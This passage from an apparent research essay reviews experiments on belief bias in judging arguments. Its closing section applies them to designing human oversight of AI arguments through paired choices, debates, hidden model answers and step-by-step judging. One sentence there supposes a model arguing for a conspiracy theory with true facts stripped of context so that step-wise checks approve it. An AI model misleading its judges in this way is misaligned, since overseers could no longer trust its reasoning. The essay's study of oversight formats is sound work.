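Students accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, by 31 percentage points when the premises came first and by 25 points when the conclusion came first. These gaps did not differ significantly, and the larger one was in the premises-first group, which should have been less biased. The order did affect logical accuracy. Students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 23 points when the premises came first, but by only 11 points when the conclusion came first, and the 11-point difference was not significant. Students who saw the conclusion first also took longer to answer, averaging 19.4 seconds compared with 15.6.

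Lambell and colleagues suggest that people naturally reason from premises to conclusion, and that seeing the conclusion first makes it harder to imagine the situation the premises describe. They also suggest that belief bias may already have been too strong to increase. That seems unlikely, because the gap in the 1983 experiments was 47 points.

The experiment shows that an unusual order can make judgments worse, but since the premises normally come first, it doesn't show that any order is better than the usual one. The three-second wait was the only change to the normal layout that might have helped. The belief gap was 29 points for students who had to look at the premises alone for three seconds and 34 points for those who saw everything at once, but with 20 students in each group, this is weak evidence that the wait helped. A larger change would be to hide the conclusion until people had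 written down what they thought followed from the premises, though studies disagree on whether belief bias disappears when people draw their own conclusions.

### Choosing between two arguments

To accept or reject a single argument, people need a response criterion, which sets how convincing an argument must be before they accept it. They don't need one to choose the better of two arguments, because they can pick whichever seems stronger. Suppose two arguments have the same conclusion but only one is valid. People who believe the conclusion may find both arguments more convincing, or may demand less of both, but neither effect favours one argument over the other.

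This format should also produce more right answers from the same discriminability. In signal detection theory, the chance of picking the valid argument is:

> Φ(d' ÷ √2)

The function Φ reverses z, converting a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The formula includes √2 because the judge compares two uncertain impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. A judge with a d' of 1 should pick the valid argument 76 per cent of the time, but could get at most 69 per cent right when judging arguments one at a time. With the d' of about 0.65 from the meta-analysis of syllogisms, the figures are 68 and 63 per cent. Judges do better with pairs because they know that exactly one of the two arguments is valid.

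Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students to pick the valid argument from pairs that shared a conclusion. In one experiment, 20 students chose correctly 69 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable ("some birds are not parrots"), 71 per cent when it was unbelievable and 68 per cent when it consisted of nonsense words.

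A further experiment with 30 students included pairs of arguments in which one conclusion was believable and the other was not, so students could have picked the believable one without reasoning. If belief makes arguments seem stronger, the acceptance rates from the 2010 experiment by Dube and colleagues imply that people should pick the valid argument about 86 per cent of the time when its conclusion is believable and 55 per cent when it is not. The students picked it 67 per cent of the time in both cases.

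One possible reason is that the side-by-side display drew attention to the premises. The two sets of premises often differed only in the order of two terms or in whether they used "all" or "no", and students could look for that difference without thinking about the conclusion. To test this, the researchers showed 52 other students both conclusions but only one set of premises at a time. Clicking on one argument revealed its premises and hid the other's.

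| Percentage of valid arguments picked | Both believable | Both unbelievable | Only the valid one believable | Only the invalid one believable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises side by side | 67 | 69 | 67 | 67 |
| One set of premises at a time | 72 | 77 | 77 | 73 |

Students did better on unbelievable conclusions than on believable ones when the premises were shown separately. The result was marginal on its own (p = 0.048), but Trippas and colleagues replicated it and found that the effect depended on people's ability and thinking style. When a pair mixed a believable argument with an unbelievable one, the students still showed no clear tendency to pick the believable one (77 versus 73 per cent, not a significant difference).

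Choosing between arguments therefore seems to remove most of people's tendency to accept conclusions they already believe, and seeing the premises together may also remove the effect of belief on their reasoning. The samples were small, so a slight bias could have gone unnoticed, but the usual bias is too large to miss. In the second 1983 experiment, accuracy was 39 points lower when belief and logic conflicted.

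In practice, the format requires someone to know that exactly one of the arguments is valid. If both are invalid, a judge who has to pick one will endorse an invalid argument.

### Symbols instead of words

Belief cannot favour a conclusion that means nothing to the judge. With letters in place of its subject matter, the roses argument becomes:

> All A are B.
> All C are B.
> Therefore, all C are A.

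Replacing familiar words with made-up ones prevents belief bias but not other mistakes. Markovits and Nantel's students still accepted many invalid arguments of this form after the replacement. In the experiments with pairs of syllogisms, nonsense words made students less confident but no more accurate. Their confidence ratings averaged about 1.9 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for the other pairs. In one of these experiments, students also spent 20 seconds on each nonsense pair, compared with 16 or 17 on the others.

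Symbols don't help with most everyday arguments, because their strength depends on their content. For example, nobody can judge whether fifty trials without side effects show that X is safe unless they know what X is and what the trials involved. Translating an argument into symbols can also hide a flaw. If one premise uses "free" to mean "without charge" and another uses it to mean "without restrictions", a translator who writes F for both will make an invalid argument look valid.

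### Considering the opposite

The advice to "consider the opposite" suits everyday evidence better than putting arguments into symbols does. For example, a death penalty supporter who dismisses a comparison of neighbouring states would have to ask whether it would have seemed as poor if it had found a deterrent effect.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments comparing the effect of considering the opposite possibility with that of an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment concerned new evidence on social issues, and the other concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than the instruction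 to be fair did. People were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted.

*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023), a later test, had less encouraging results. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study's plan before the researchers collected data. The study compared considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, and appealing to social norms. People in the control group evaluated evidence in a biased way, and none of the three techniques significantly reduced this bias. The appeal to social norms did reduce people's preference for reading material that agreed with them.

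Even when the prompt reduces bias, people may not be judging arguments any better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may split the difference between their first judgment and the opposite one, or that they may become less certain and choose something near the middle of the scale. Suppose someone rates a good argument 6 when it supports her side and 3 when it opposes it. After the prompt, she might rate it 5 and 4. That would reduce her bias, but if she did the same with bad arguments, she would be no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

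The wording of the prompt probably matters too. *Questionable decisions* (Lewis, 2019) reprints a summary of three experiments by Catapano, Tormala and Rucker with 2,734 participants. People became less receptive to the opposing view when they came up with arguments for it from the perspective of someone who held it, even though coming up with such arguments is supposed to make people more open. It may therefore be safer to ask judges to imagine a different result than to imagine being an opponent.

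### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram that shows which reasons support which claims. The maps in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) have the conclusion at the top, with supporting reasons under green brackets and objections under red ones. Claims that support the conclusion only in combination share a bracket, while independent reasons have their own. Boxes with dashed borders contain assumptions that are unstated in the text.

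A map of the roses argument would need a dashed box for the assumption that everything with petals is a flower. Readers may have supplied that assumption from their own knowledge without noticing, and the map would show them that the argument depends on it.

Cullen and colleagues studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton that 105 first-year students took between 2013 and 2017. The students mapped arguments from philosophy papers, spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and received detailed feedback. On the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, they answered on average 2.6 more questions correctly after the course than before it. A control group of 56 students improved by 0.5 questions. The difference was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for a single course.

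A grader marked essays by 15 students from a seminar and 44 from a lecture course without knowing who wrote each essay. The seminar students scored higher for structure, accuracy and understanding, averaging 7.5 for understanding compared with 5.8 for the lecture students.

Cullen and colleagues did not assign students to the seminar at random, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of an intensive course with individual feedback. They also cite other recent studies of argument mapping that found only slight improvements on the LSAT. More importantly, neither the test nor the essays measured whether students favoured conclusions they already believed. The students also learned to draw maps, so the course trained the people judging the arguments as well as changing how the arguments were presented.

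In 2018, Cullen and colleagues ran laboratory experiments that came closer to testing presentation alone. Some participants saw a ready-made map of each argument, and others saw a matching prose description. Participants had to identify each argument's logical structure, so these experiments also measured comprehension rather than bias.

Other research on argument maps has similar aims. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews studies of their use in writing, learning and reasoning. In *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific Diagramming Tools on Writing* (2016), Barstow, Fazio and colleagues tested whether diagrams helped psychology students write the introduction to a research paper. Daily Nous' *An Accessible and User Friendly Argument Mapping App* (2023) says that mapping courses may make people more fair-minded about contentious issues. But most of its explanations for why maps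 work, such as freeing up memory and putting claims in a clear order, are about understanding an argument.

Understanding an argument better does not necessarily make people judge it more fairly. Hostile readers can use an argument map to find every claim they could attack, and in Taber and Lodge's experiments the people who knew most about politics were often the most biased. An experimenter could test whether maps reduce bias by giving supporters and opponents the same political arguments, some as maps and some as prose. If maps reduce bias, the two sides' ratings would be closer together for the maps than for the prose.

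*The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments* (2009) reports an experiment that crossed format with belief in this way, using arguments about eight local and national policy issues. People argued against or discounted arguments they disagreed with, whatever the format. The strength of this bias depended on their political sophistication and on how strong their attitudes already were. A more radical change of format might still help, but this result is a reason to doubt that rearranging a political argument will make people judge it impartially.

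### Formats for judging AI arguments

Developers who collect human verdicts on AI arguments can choose the format, so they could easily adopt several of these ideas. The simplest would be to show a model's reasons before its answer. The results with syllogisms suggest that this might help judges follow the logic but would not make them less biased. It would also make little difference on a two-choice question, where the judge knows both possible answers from the start.

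Asking people to choose between two arguments is more promising, and developers already ask people which of two outputs they prefer. If both outputs reach the same answer, a judge's belief in that answer gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice should depend more on the reasoning. This idea extends the work on syllogisms but has not been tested, and everyday arguments rarely match as closely as the paired syllogisms did. In an AI debate, belief can still affect the choice, because the two arguments have opposite conclusions and the judge may believe one of them.

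Hiding which answer the model prefers would address a different problem, the judge's trust in the machine. Debates between two copies of the same model already hide this preference, because the judge sees a case for each answer. Recchia and colleagues also found that people deferred less to GPT-3.5 after reading arguments for both answers.

Hiding the model's preference may not be enough if the judge hears only one side. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges usually gave in when the consultant disagreed with them, even though the experimenters had chosen the consultant's side at random.

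A developer who hides the model's answer from a judge can still use the model's track record afterwards. Suppose the model is right 75 per cent of the time and the judge, without seeing its answer, is right 60 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. Before the judge's verdict, the odds in favour of the model's answer are 3 to 1. If the judge agrees, the developer should multiply those odds by 1.5, which gives the answer an 82 per cent chance of being right. If the judge disagrees, the developer should divide them by 1.5, which gives 67 per cent. The model's answer is still more likely to be right than wrong after a disagreement, but the developer can see which answers most need checking. If the judge had known the model's answer and record, the judge might already have taken them into account, and the developer would be counting them twice. No one has yet tested this calculation with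 real judges, whose errors may well coincide with the model's.

Developers could also conceal that an argument came from an AI system. In one experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the stated source of the advice explained about 2 per cent of the variation in how credible people found it and about 1 per cent in their willingness to follow it. Judges may care more about a particular model's reputation, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning that a model was politically biased made it less persuasive. Hiding the source would remove this kind of distrust whether or not the model deserved it. Belief bias would remain, because the judge would still see the conclusion.

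Splitting an argument into steps and giving them to different people could hide the final conclusion from most of them. Their beliefs about the conclusion could not then affect their verdicts, although they might have beliefs about the individual steps. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* gives some grounds for optimism, reporting that many studies have found that breaking down and reorganising information makes people's decisions more accurate. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues asked judges for verdicts on whole questions, so their results do not show whether judging AI arguments step by step would work better.

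Errors in judging individual steps would add up over a long argument. Suppose judges accept 95 per cent of sound steps and 40 per cent of faulty ones, and an argument passes only if they accept every step. A ten-step argument would pass 60 per cent of the time if every step were sound (0.95¹⁰) and 25 per cent of the time if one step were faulty (0.95⁹ × 0.4). The judges' d' would be about 1.9 for a single step but only 0.9 for the whole argument. Developers could ask several people to judge each step, but this would not correct errors that most of them shared.

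Some faults also can't be found in any single step. For example, a model might argue for a conspiracy theory with true facts but leave out their context, and people who checked those facts one by one might approve them all. Someone would still have to judge whether the approved steps together supported the conclusion, and that person would have to know what the conclusion was.
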